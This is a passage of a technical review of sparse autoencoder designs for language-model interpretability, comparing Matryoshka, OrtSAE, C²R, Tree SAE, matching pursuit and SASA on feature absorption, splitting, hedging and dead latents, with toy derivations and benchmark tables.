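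Artificial data can rule out rare features as an explanation for silent latents. In the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, even the rarest feature is set to occur about 500 times in a million samples, so a latent that stays silent for a million samples does not properly represent any feature. A shortage of features cannot explain the silence either, because there are four times as many features as latents. At an L0 of 15, many latents in BatchTopK SAEs still counted as dead despite AuxK, and Matryoshka SAEs had even more dead latents.

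These latents still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima. If so, giving such latents a gradient may not be enough, because the gradient leads back to the same solution.

The benchmark also shows that a low dead count is a poor way to choose between designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time based on the remaining error, never had a dead latent and reconstructed the data best, but their latents were poor detectors of the true features. Matryoshka SAEs had the most trouble with dead latents at low L0, but at higher L0 their latents matched the true features better than those of any other design tested.

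## Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries

The training loss creates the incentive for absorption, so reviving dead latents does not remove it. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change that loss. The first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own, so more specific latents elsewhere cannot fill gaps left by a general latent there. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda describe the design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They adapted it from Matryoshka representation learning, which trains the first entries of a vector to be useful without the rest.

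### The nested loss

The latents have a fixed order, and a prefix is the first *m* of them. The designer chooses several prefix sizes, the largest of which is the whole dictionary. A level is the group of latents that one prefix adds to the previous one. The main experiment on Gemma 2 2B used five levels:

| Level | Latents added | Prefix size | Reconstructions that use this level |
|---|---|---|---|
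| 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 4 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 14,336 | 3 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 30,720 | 2 |
| 5 | 34,816 | 65,536 | 1 |

If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent *i* and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of prefix sizes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

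where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the AuxK loss. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the encoder once for all 65,536 latents.
2. Apply the BatchTopK rule to the whole dictionary, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.
3. Start the reconstruction from the decoder bias.
4. Add the contributions of the first 2,048 latents and record the squared error.
5. Add the next level to the same running total, record the error again, and repeat until every level is in.
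6. Sum the five errors and the AuxK loss, and update all the weights.

Because step 2 covers the whole dictionary, no level has its own quota of active latents. In a similar SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents, a sixteenth of the dictionary, accounted for 22 of the 32 active ones.

The prefix sizes can also be sampled anew for each batch from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours small values. Random sizes could in theory produce a smoother progression from general to specific latents, because the boundaries move. On Gemma, with about 16,000 latents, random prefixes scored about the same as fixed ones on most measures and slightly worse on two. They also complicate training across several processors, so the researchers used fixed sizes for their main experiment.

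### Why a gap in a general latent becomes costly

In a hypothetical example, the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is "short", and their directions are orthogonal with length 1. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. The SAE has two latents and two prefixes, and the first prefix contains only the general latent.

| | Separate latents | Complete absorption |
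|---|---|---|
| First prefix, error on parent alone | 0 | 0 |
| First prefix, error on both features | 1 | 2 |
| Whole dictionary, error on any input | 0 | 0 |
| Expected total error | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

An ordinary SAE measures error only for the whole dictionary. That error is zero with or without absorption, so training favours absorption because it has a lower L0. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption doubles the expected error, because the first prefix, which cannot represent "short" in either case, also loses the S direction when the general latent does not fire on that word.

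An L1 penalty still favors absorption. If it applies to each prefix and the general latent's decoder direction stays correct, complete absorption has a lower loss than separate latents only when λ is above about 0.87. A penalty that strong would shrink ordinary activations by more than 40%. However, a little partial absorption lowers the loss at any λ. With λ = 0.1, the best activation for the general latent is 0.95 when the parent occurs alone and about 0.90 when the child is also present. In an ordinary SAE, the best activation when both are present is zero.

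Under TopK or BatchTopK, a weak activation takes up a place just as a strong one does, so only complete absorption frees a place for another latent. How much this harms reconstruction depends on how many levels separate the two latents. If the general latent is in level 1 and the specific one is in level 5, four of the five reconstructions include the general latent without the specific one, and each loses the S direction. If the specific latent is in level 2, only one reconstruction loses it.

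Nesting does not protect against absorption when the general and specific latents are in the same level. Every reconstruction includes both or neither, so the general latent can fail to fire without adding error, and the incentive for absorption is as strong as in an ordinary SAE. In the Gemma experiment, level 5 holds more than half the dictionary. Random prefixes avoid this problem in principle, because a boundary sometimes falls between any two latents, but the test scores did not show this advantage.

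Training tends to put parents before their children. A latent in level 1 contributes to all five reconstructions, so filling that level with latents that are useful on many inputs reduces the loss most, and a parent is at least as common as its child. The same pressure discourages composition, in which a single latent represents a combination of features. With three colours and three shapes, six latents in level 1 can represent every input if each colour and each shape has its own latent, whereas six latents for combinations such as "red triangle" would cover only six of the nine combinations.

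*C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, objects that nesting lacks a clear theoretical explanation. The calculation above explains nesting for two features, but it does not prove that training on thousands of features finds the right solution. Later latents can also affect early ones, although *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the design to data on users' behaviour, says that later latents cannot change earlier prefixes. In step 2, a strong later latent can push an early one out of the active set, and in step 6, the errors of the larger prefixes also update the early latents.

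### Tests on an artificial tree and on children's stories

The first test used 20 features arranged in a tree of parents and children. Each feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and inputs contained 1.23 features on average. The researchers trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, on 8 million inputs. The Matryoshka SAE used ten random prefixes per batch.

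The ordinary SAE showed clear absorption. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed active when their child latents fired, and its decoder directions matched the true features with only small errors. The comparison was not entirely even, because the training details list automatic adjustment of sparsity towards the true average only for the Matryoshka SAE. Both SAEs also had exactly as many latents as features, which is unlikely for SAEs trained on a language model.

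The second test was a search for a real example in a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent.

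A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names did not have these gaps. It was 25 times as wide as the ordinary SAE in which the gaps appeared, so a shortage of specific latents cannot explain the improvement. This single example does not show how common the effect is.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The largest test used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 on 500 million tokens. They compared them with six other designs from SAEBench, using the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

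| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Both designs use the same activation rule and L0, so the nested loss is the most likely cause of the difference in absorption. There are also fewer latents per letter, which indicates less splitting.

To measure how far latents were built from shared parts, the researchers trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of two further SAEs, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka, with 36,864 latents each. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The Matryoshka latents therefore shared fewer parts, though much shared structure remained.

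Two other tests checked whether latents isolate a concept well enough to remove it. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns from data in which two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender. Researchers then switch off the latents for the unwanted property and measure how well the classifier predicts the intended one. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse. The Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the other designs on both tests. They also beat BatchTopK SAEs on 35 classification tasks at every L0, although other designs caught up at higher L0. Their automated interpretability scores were about the same as those of BatchTopK SAEs.

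The advantage did not extend to small models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the features in advance. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports no significant difference from other designs in how well latents matched board features, and somewhat worse results at an L0 of 150 or more. An L0 that high is hardly sparse for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions.

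### What nesting costs

The drop in variance explained from 72% to 70% means the reconstruction error is about 7% higher. Some loss is unavoidable, since the design rules out arrangements that let an ordinary SAE use fewer active latents. The effect on the language model was smaller, and at higher L0 values, next-token loss with the Matryoshka reconstruction was about the same as with other designs.

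Training with five levels took about 50% longer. Peter and Søgaard (2025) independently developed a nested TopK design in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They report that each step took about 1.25 times as long with three levels. The increase is modest because the encoder, which uses the most compute, still runs only once. Their prefixes had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. If compute is proportional to width, training separate SAEs of those sizes would take 1.75 times as much compute as training the largest alone, so nesting saves compute for anyone who wants all three.

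However, when the Gemma researchers cut a Matryoshka SAE at each of its five prefixes, the smaller dictionaries explained less variance than separate, ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and L0. Peter and Søgaard compared their prefixes with an alternative that takes less compute, an ordinary SAE cut down to the latents with the highest average squared activation. The nested SAEs had lower reconstruction error, but the latents of the cut-down SAEs were more interpretable. That result comes from an early layer of Gemma 2 2B and only 50 million training tokens, so it does not overturn the equal interpretability scores at layer 12.

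Dead latents are another problem at low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame them for the drop in Matryoshka SAEs' performance at the sparsest settings of their artificial benchmark. They trace part of the problem to AuxK, which trains dead latents on the error left by the whole dictionary. A dead latent in the first level needs to help reduce the error left by the first prefix, which is much larger.

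Their version therefore calculates a separate AuxK loss for each prefix, which trains the dead latents of a level to reconstruct that prefix's error. In SAEs with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, this reduced the number of dead latents, though not to zero, and improved the match with the true features, especially at low L0.

### Hedging in the inner levels

The first prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE, so its latents hedge. In the example of "starts with S" and "short", the first prefix cannot use the full dictionary's latent for "short", so adding 24% of the "short" direction to the general latent lowers the prefix's expected error from 0.050 to 0.038.

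Hedging also makes a low absorption score harder to interpret. It changes the general latent's encoder in the opposite direction from absorption, so a hedged latent is more likely to fire on "short". This lowers the score even though the latent no longer represents the parent alone.

*Feature Hedging* proposes to balance the two effects against each other by giving the error of each prefix its own weight $\beta_m$:

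$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

When training uses an L1 penalty, each prefix's weight multiplies its penalty as well as its reconstruction loss. Setting every weight to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the last to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

The researchers first tried this on one parent, present on 25% of inputs, and three children, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE had four latents, with only the parent's latent in the first prefix. They started it from the correct solution to see where training would take it:

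| Weight on the first prefix | Children's directions in the parent latent's encoder |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negative (absorption) |
| 0.25 | Almost none |
| Unlimited | Positive (hedging) |

A single weight cannot suit every child feature, because more common children create more pressure to hedge. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still hedged the most common child slightly and lost some activation to the rarest. Each child would need its own weight, and the researchers suggest learning these weights as future work.

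The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used five prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40. The last weight was 1, and each earlier weight was a fixed multiple of the next. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. The comparison used ten trained SAEs for each multiplier, which makes it more reliable than most in this field.

A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on targeted probe perturbation, splitting and sparse probing, and absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal worked better with higher multipliers. The researchers could not explain this difference, since targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal should measure the same thing.

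Mildly reducing the weight on smaller prefixes can help, but a severe reduction makes absorption worse. In an earlier experiment, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested weights proportional to the number of latents in each level. Next-token loss improved to about that of BatchTopK, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse, so the researchers kept equal weights. This result seems to contradict the case for reweighting, probably because these weights fall off much more steeply. With the five levels in the main Gemma experiment, they would give the first prefix a seventeenth of the last one's weight, compared with about a third under a multiplier of 0.75.

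The same paper also tested a variant that stops the errors of larger prefixes from updating earlier levels. At low L0 this reduced absorption, but it worsened loss recovered, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. Hedging is a plausible cause of the worse results, because *Feature Hedging* treats this variant as putting unlimited weight on the inner prefix, and the toy SAE hedged most in that case.

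### Absorption that remains within levels

The loss does not protect a parent and child in the same level, and experiments with different numbers of levels suggest that this matters. All three versions in the table had 65,536 latents and were trained on 200 million tokens of text.

| Levels | Share of the dictionary in the last level | Compared with five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | More absorption, better loss recovered |
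| 5 | 53% | – |
| 10 | 37% | Slightly less absorption, much worse loss recovered and interpretability scores |

Absorption within levels would produce this pattern, because larger levels contain more pairs of parent and child features. The evidence is indirect, since changing the number of levels also changes how much the early latents count in the loss. The small gain from ten levels suggests that adding more levels is an inefficient way to remove the remaining absorption.

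Later papers also describe nesting as an incomplete solution, although they do not measure absorption separately within levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) notes that latents in a single prefix can still be redundant or composed, and presents a method intended to distil a smaller set of consistently useful ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) states that nesting only partially addresses splitting and absorption.

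*SAE++* (2026) raises a different concern. Every larger prefix reuses the early latents, so if the first level represents the wrong concepts, the later levels have to build on them. The supporting analysis replaces the SAE with a linear model whose directions are all orthogonal, so it doesn't show how much this possible weakness affects trained SAEs.

### Use in Gemma Scope 2

The most prominent use of nested training so far is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December. It provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The standard widths are about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and some SAEs have as many as a million. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that training used "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce absorption. The SAEs use JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK, so the nested loss can be used with more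 than one activation function.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also used the order of the latents to initialize models that cover several layers at once, starting them from prefixes of the single-layer SAEs. The first prefixes of different layers contained many of the same concepts, so the team had to skip latents that closely matched ones already chosen from earlier layers.

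For the release, McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on frequent latents that eliminated those firing on more than 10% of tokens. A latent for a very common parent concept, such as "noun", would exceed that limit, so the first level may be unable to represent each of the most general concepts with a single latent.

The release also leaves open how well nesting works on larger models. Its main evaluations cover reconstruction, firing frequency and automated interpretability, but not absorption, and McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting. But researchers already rely on these SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of the stability of groups of active latents, uses them for every figure in its main text.

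## Other changes aimed at splitting and absorption

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption but have drawbacks, and other researchers have tried to achieve a similar reduction with smaller drawbacks. Some penalise overlapping latents, some alter the training text, and others change how an SAE builds and selects its latents.

### Pushing decoder directions apart

Absorption and composition both make decoder directions more alike. With complete absorption in the toy experiment, the general and specific latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the two features are orthogonal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on this similarity to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

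$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\, j\neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, and *C*(*i*) is a random group of 8,192 latents that includes it. Comparing every latent with all 65,535 others would be too slow, so the procedure randomly splits the dictionary into eight new groups each time. Two similar latents land in the same group about one time in eight. When the researchers applied the penalty only on every fifth step, at five times the weight, training took 11% longer than for a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 15% longer for a Matryoshka SAE.

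The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and L0 values from 25 to 130. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower than in a BatchTopK SAE. The table shows results at the same width and L0 on layer 20 of two models.

| | Gemma 2 2B, absorption | Gemma 2 2B, variance explained | Llama 3 8B, absorption | Llama 3 8B, variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 22.0% | 84.3% | 14.8% | 76.9% |
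| OrtSAE | 9.5% | 83.6% | 7.0% | 76.2% |
| Matryoshka | 1.5% | 81.1% | 2.2% | 72.2% |

OrtSAE removed a little over half of the absorption and raised the reconstruction error by 3–4%. The Matryoshka SAE removed 85–93% of it and raised the error by 20%. The extra error made little difference to the language model's predictions on layer 12 at an L0 of 70, where the BatchTopK, OrtSAE and Matryoshka reconstructions all raised next-token loss by 0.078 to 0.079. At an L0 of 40, the increase was 0.109 for BatchTopK, 0.111 for OrtSAE and 0.125 for Matryoshka, so OrtSAE preserves the predictions better than Matryoshka mainly when the codes are sparse.

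The penalty probably leaves some absorption because many absorbing latents overlap only slightly with the direction they absorb. The latent for "short" in Gemma, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction. That overlap adds almost nothing to the penalty, since the average OrtSAE latent on layer 20 of Gemma still had a similarity of 0.11 with its nearest neighbour after training.

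OrtSAE is also a large-scale version of the test Till proposed for distinguishing merging from composition. The small rise in error is evidence for composition, and so are some of the decompositions. For example, a BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" is close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty.

The evidence that the penalty also frees latents for new features is weaker. About 9% of the OrtSAE latents had a similarity below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, while 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents had a similarity below 0.2 with every OrtSAE latent. But a dead latent with a random direction would also fall below this threshold, and in a later comparison 4.6% of the latents in an OrtSAE were dead.

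### Penalising inconsistent use of latents

That comparison comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *C²R*. They consider the decoder the wrong place to address absorption, because absorption shows up in which inputs a latent fires on. They trace both splitting and absorption to sparsity rules that apply to each input separately. On the word "short", such a rule favors using one latent instead of two, and nothing requires the same latent to supply the S direction on every word that starts with S.

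Their added loss, cross-sample consistency regularisation, looks at a latent's activity over a whole batch. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent *i*'s activations on all inputs in the batch, and let *j* be the latent with the most similar decoder direction. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, or zero if that is negative. The search for the nearest latent uses the same random groups as OrtSAE.

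A small increase in activation lengthens $z_i$ less when latent $i$ is already active on many inputs than when it is rarely active. Supplying the S direction through the general latent should therefore add less to the penalty than supplying it through the latent for "short".

The toy experiment with a parent and child feature tests this argument. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. The degree of absorption is δ. The table compares the L1 penalty per input with the two parts of the new loss. The batch lengths are divided by the square root of the batch size.

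| δ | L1 cost | Sum of batch lengths | ρ² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.300 | 0.724 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.286 | 0.707 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 1 (complete) | 0.271 | 0.763 | 0.50 | 0.382 |

The L1 column agrees with the diagnosis, because a cost counted input by input falls steadily as absorption increases. The sum of batch lengths reverses this preference between no absorption and complete absorption, but it is lowest in between, at

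$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

where *A* is the total squared activation of the general feature when it occurs alone, and *B* that of the specific feature. Jin and colleagues measured a median ratio *A*/*B* of about 82 in real absorbing pairs, for which the minimum lies at δ ≈ 0.10. They describe their result as a conditional guarantee against absorption, and found that 88% of 4,555 pairs met the condition. Meeting it means that a pair currently absorbs more than this minimum, so the batch lengths push absorption down to about 10% in a typical pair, and not to zero.

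Only the product is lowest at zero absorption, because of ρ², the same quantity that OrtSAE penalises. In an experiment that used the batch lengths without ρ², absorption was 5.2%, slightly below the full method's 5.9%, but the SAE preserved the model's predictions much less well, with a score of 0.84 instead of 0.96. Consistency across inputs can thus reduce absorption, but it needs the similarity weight to avoid merging unrelated latents.

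Calling per-input sparsity the root cause of absorption is too strong. The toy proof relies on absorption both improving sparsity and keeping the reconstruction error at zero. Matryoshka SAEs change only the second condition, yet they show less absorption than SAEs with the consistency loss. Pooling the limit on active latents over a batch is also not enough to prevent absorption, since BatchTopK does this and still shows it.

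The next table shows averages over five training runs for each design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The prediction score is like loss recovered but compares the full next-token distributions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.962 |
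| OrtSAE | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.960 |

The consistency loss cut absorption by about two-thirds with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the uncertainty. The evidence on splitting is weak, because a value of 1.04 means one letter of 26 used a second latent, and the ranges for BatchTopK and C²R overlap.

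The ranking was similar on Llama 3 8B, where absorption was 14.7% for BatchTopK, 9.8% for OrtSAE, 4.1% with the consistency loss and 3.5% for Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B the consistency loss had the lowest rate, though every design was below 1%. In spurious correlation removal on Gemma, the SAE trained with the consistency loss scored 0.105, compared with 0.117 for Matryoshka, 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for BatchTopK. About 0.9% of its latents were dead, far fewer than in OrtSAE.

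Doubling the penalty's weight from the chosen value of 5 lowered absorption further, from 5.9% to 4.3%, but also lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952.

### Masking part of the training text

Absorption depends on which features occur together, so changing the data might reduce it. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) give each token a 30% chance of being replaced by "..." before the language model processes the text. The SAE then trains on the resulting activations with its usual loss. The researchers expect this to break up common combinations of features and so make the SAE less likely to learn latents that rely on them.

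They added masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on 500 million tokens. Their absorption score rises to 100 as absorption disappears, so the table shows 100 minus the score.

| | L0 of 20 | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, no masking | 9.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, masking | 5.4% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Pythia-160M, no masking | 13.9% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
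| Pythia-160M, masking | 11.5% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

Masking reduced absorption at every L0 on Pythia, but on Gemma it reduced absorption only in the two sparsest settings and increased it in the other two. Variance explained changed by about one percentage point at most, falling slightly at low L0 and rising at high L0. At an L0 of 20, classifiers trained on the latents also did better with masking on eight datasets that differed from their training data, by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma.

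Masking probably does not work for the proposed reason. The word "short" starts with S in any context, so hiding its neighbours never makes the child feature occur without its parent, and the strict hierarchy that favours complete absorption remains. Masking could instead act through sparsity. If a BatchTopK rule activates few latents on the many identical masks, more are left for ordinary words, and a higher L0 generally means less absorption on Gemma. This would also explain why the benefit was largest in the sparsest codes. Measuring L0 on unmasked text would test this.

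### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption in the toy experiment depends on the general latent having different encoder and decoder directions. An SAE with tied weights uses the same direction for both. Tying the weights in that experiment removes absorption completely, and the SAE recovers all four features.

This cure has a limit even in the simplest setting. Take a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$, and two tied latents that point along $f_1 - f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$, scaled to length 1. When the parent occurs alone, both fire at 0.71 and their outputs add up to $f_1$. When the child is present too, the first latent is silent and the second fires at 1.41, which gives $f_1 + f_2$. The reconstruction is exact, yet neither latent represents either feature. If the child is present on a share *q* of the parent's inputs, the average L1 cost on those inputs is

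$$\sqrt{2} \;\text{ for the mixed pair}, \qquad 1 + q \;\text{ for separate latents}$$

The mixed pair therefore has a lower loss than separate latents once *q* exceeds about 0.41. In the toy experiment *q* is 0.20, so separate latents have the lower loss.

Tying can cause reconstruction error when features overlap. A second toy experiment used ten features in nine dimensions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1 between every pair. A tied SAE again recovered the features, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero. A separate encoder direction can point slightly away from overlapping features to avoid picking them up, whereas a tied latent picks up about a tenth of each feature that overlaps positively with its own.

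A language model presumably has many more overlapping features, so both the benefit and the drawback of tying could be quite different there. Tying also does not solve other problems. In the hedging calculation, hedging occurred even though the single latent had identical encoder and decoder directions, and the tied SAEs that Bereska and colleagues trained still seemed to split features when the sparsity penalty was weak.

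### Building a hierarchy into the dictionary

*Tree SAE*, a design by Cao and colleagues, gives each latent below the top level either a parent at a higher level or no parent. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does, so the parent stays active on the cases its own children cover. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each level together with those above it must reconstruct the input.

The tree also has to be learned. A child assigned to a parent that seldom fires would receive almost no gradient, so training periodically moves dead children to parents with a large accumulated error. In one SAE with four levels and an L0 of 32, these moves cut the share of latents that stayed dead in one level from about 8% to almost none. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents as a weakness of the design.

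A child latent can fire only when its parent does without being a more specific version of it. One latent in a Tree SAE fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Some of the latents that fire only when it does are more specific versions of it, but another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent is only weakly active. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five closest to the direction of a linear probe trained to detect when the child fires. By this standard, Tree SAEs contained substantially more valid pairs than the other designs, though some of the pairs in their trees still failed.

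The main comparison used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs were slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs on composition, but reconstructed more accurately than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. The average number of active latents in each level was also matched to that of the Matryoshka SAE, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

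On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs when both had 6,144 latents, and about the same when both had 49,152. This comparison does not isolate the effect of width, because L0 rose in proportion to width. GPT-2 small is also too small for the first-letter test to be reliable.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a two-level sparse autoencoder in which top-level latents route inputs to lower-level ones. A separate reconstruction term for the top level gives its latents their own meaning. Another term pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others. It is meant to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", but it also proved very effective against dead latents.

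### Selecting latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once, so a latent cannot take account of what the others have already explained. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces this step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse codes:

1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the input.
2. Subtract its contribution.
3. Find the latent that best matches what remains, and repeat up to a set number of steps.

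After each subtraction, the remainder is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. A general latent could therefore capture the broad concept first, and a specific latent could then add what is distinctive, without either having to be orthogonal to the other latents in the dictionary.

Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed their inputs more accurately than any other design tested, but did significantly worse than TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. The matching pursuit latents also scored lower on automated interpretability. These findings agree with the results on artificial data.

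The selection rule is a likely reason, because taking the best match first favours the absorbed code. Suppose that the input is $f_1 + f_2$ and the dictionary has one latent for $f_1$ alone and another for the two features combined. The combined latent matches the input with a strength of 1.41, against 1 for the $f_1$ latent, so the algorithm picks the combined latent first and has nothing left to reconstruct. Separate latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$ would need two steps.

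### Latents with several dimensions

Splitting can also come from tiling, in which many latents cover one feature that varies in several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on the number. If a feature fills *d* dimensions, at most *k* latents can fire for it, and *k* is below *d*, then the number of latents needed for a reconstruction error of ε grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

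With one active latent, halving the error at least doubles the bound on the number of latents for a two-dimensional feature and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional one. Once the number of active latents, *k*, reaches the feature's dimension, *d*, only *d* latents are necessary.

An L1 penalty can favor adding more latents even when the existing ones already span a feature's subspace. Representing a unit vector halfway between two orthogonal latents requires an activation of about 0.71 on each, for an L1 norm of about 1.41. A single latent pointing in the vector's direction would reduce that to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such intermediate direction lowers the best achievable loss for a feature that is spread evenly over all directions in its subspace. The proof does not extend to TopK SAEs.

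SASA replaces single latents with groups, each of which can represent a whole subspace. Only the groups with the largest total activation fire on each input, and no sparsity penalty applies within a group. A separate penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions, so a group assigned to a simple feature does not have to use all its capacity.

The example of months shows how this can reduce splitting. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents of a public SAE that responded to the names of months, but only 8 SASA groups that did. One group contained all twelve months, arranged in a ring in calendar order.

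The matched comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2 small and 24,576 decoder directions. SASA divided these into 4,096 groups of six and activated 20 groups per token, so its L0 was 120, the same as the other designs. Results are averages over three training runs.

| | SASA | Best of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
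| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

The third row shows whether the units that detect, for instance, weekdays also distinguish one weekday from another. Each design could use at most six decoder directions for this test.

SASA fell 1.3 percentage points short of perfect recovery, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the other designs, so its reconstruction did roughly three to four times as much damage to the model's predictions.

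The result for concept families also depends on what counts as a unit. That test treated a whole SASA group as one unit, so directions within a group could not absorb from each other. When the researchers reduced the groups from six dimensions to two, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka figure. The first-letter test scored each direction separately, and the same reduction raised mean absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so SASA's advantage on letters is harder to attribute to how units were counted.

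In this comparison, the Matryoshka SAE had more full absorption of first letters than BatchTopK, the reverse of every result on Gemma. This reversal is another reason to be cautious about results on GPT-2 small. SASA's lead on concept families did hold at 49,152 directions and at each L0 tested there.

### Changing what the loss measures

Replacing the sparsity penalty with description length does not solve the problem, because absorption and composition can both shorten the description.

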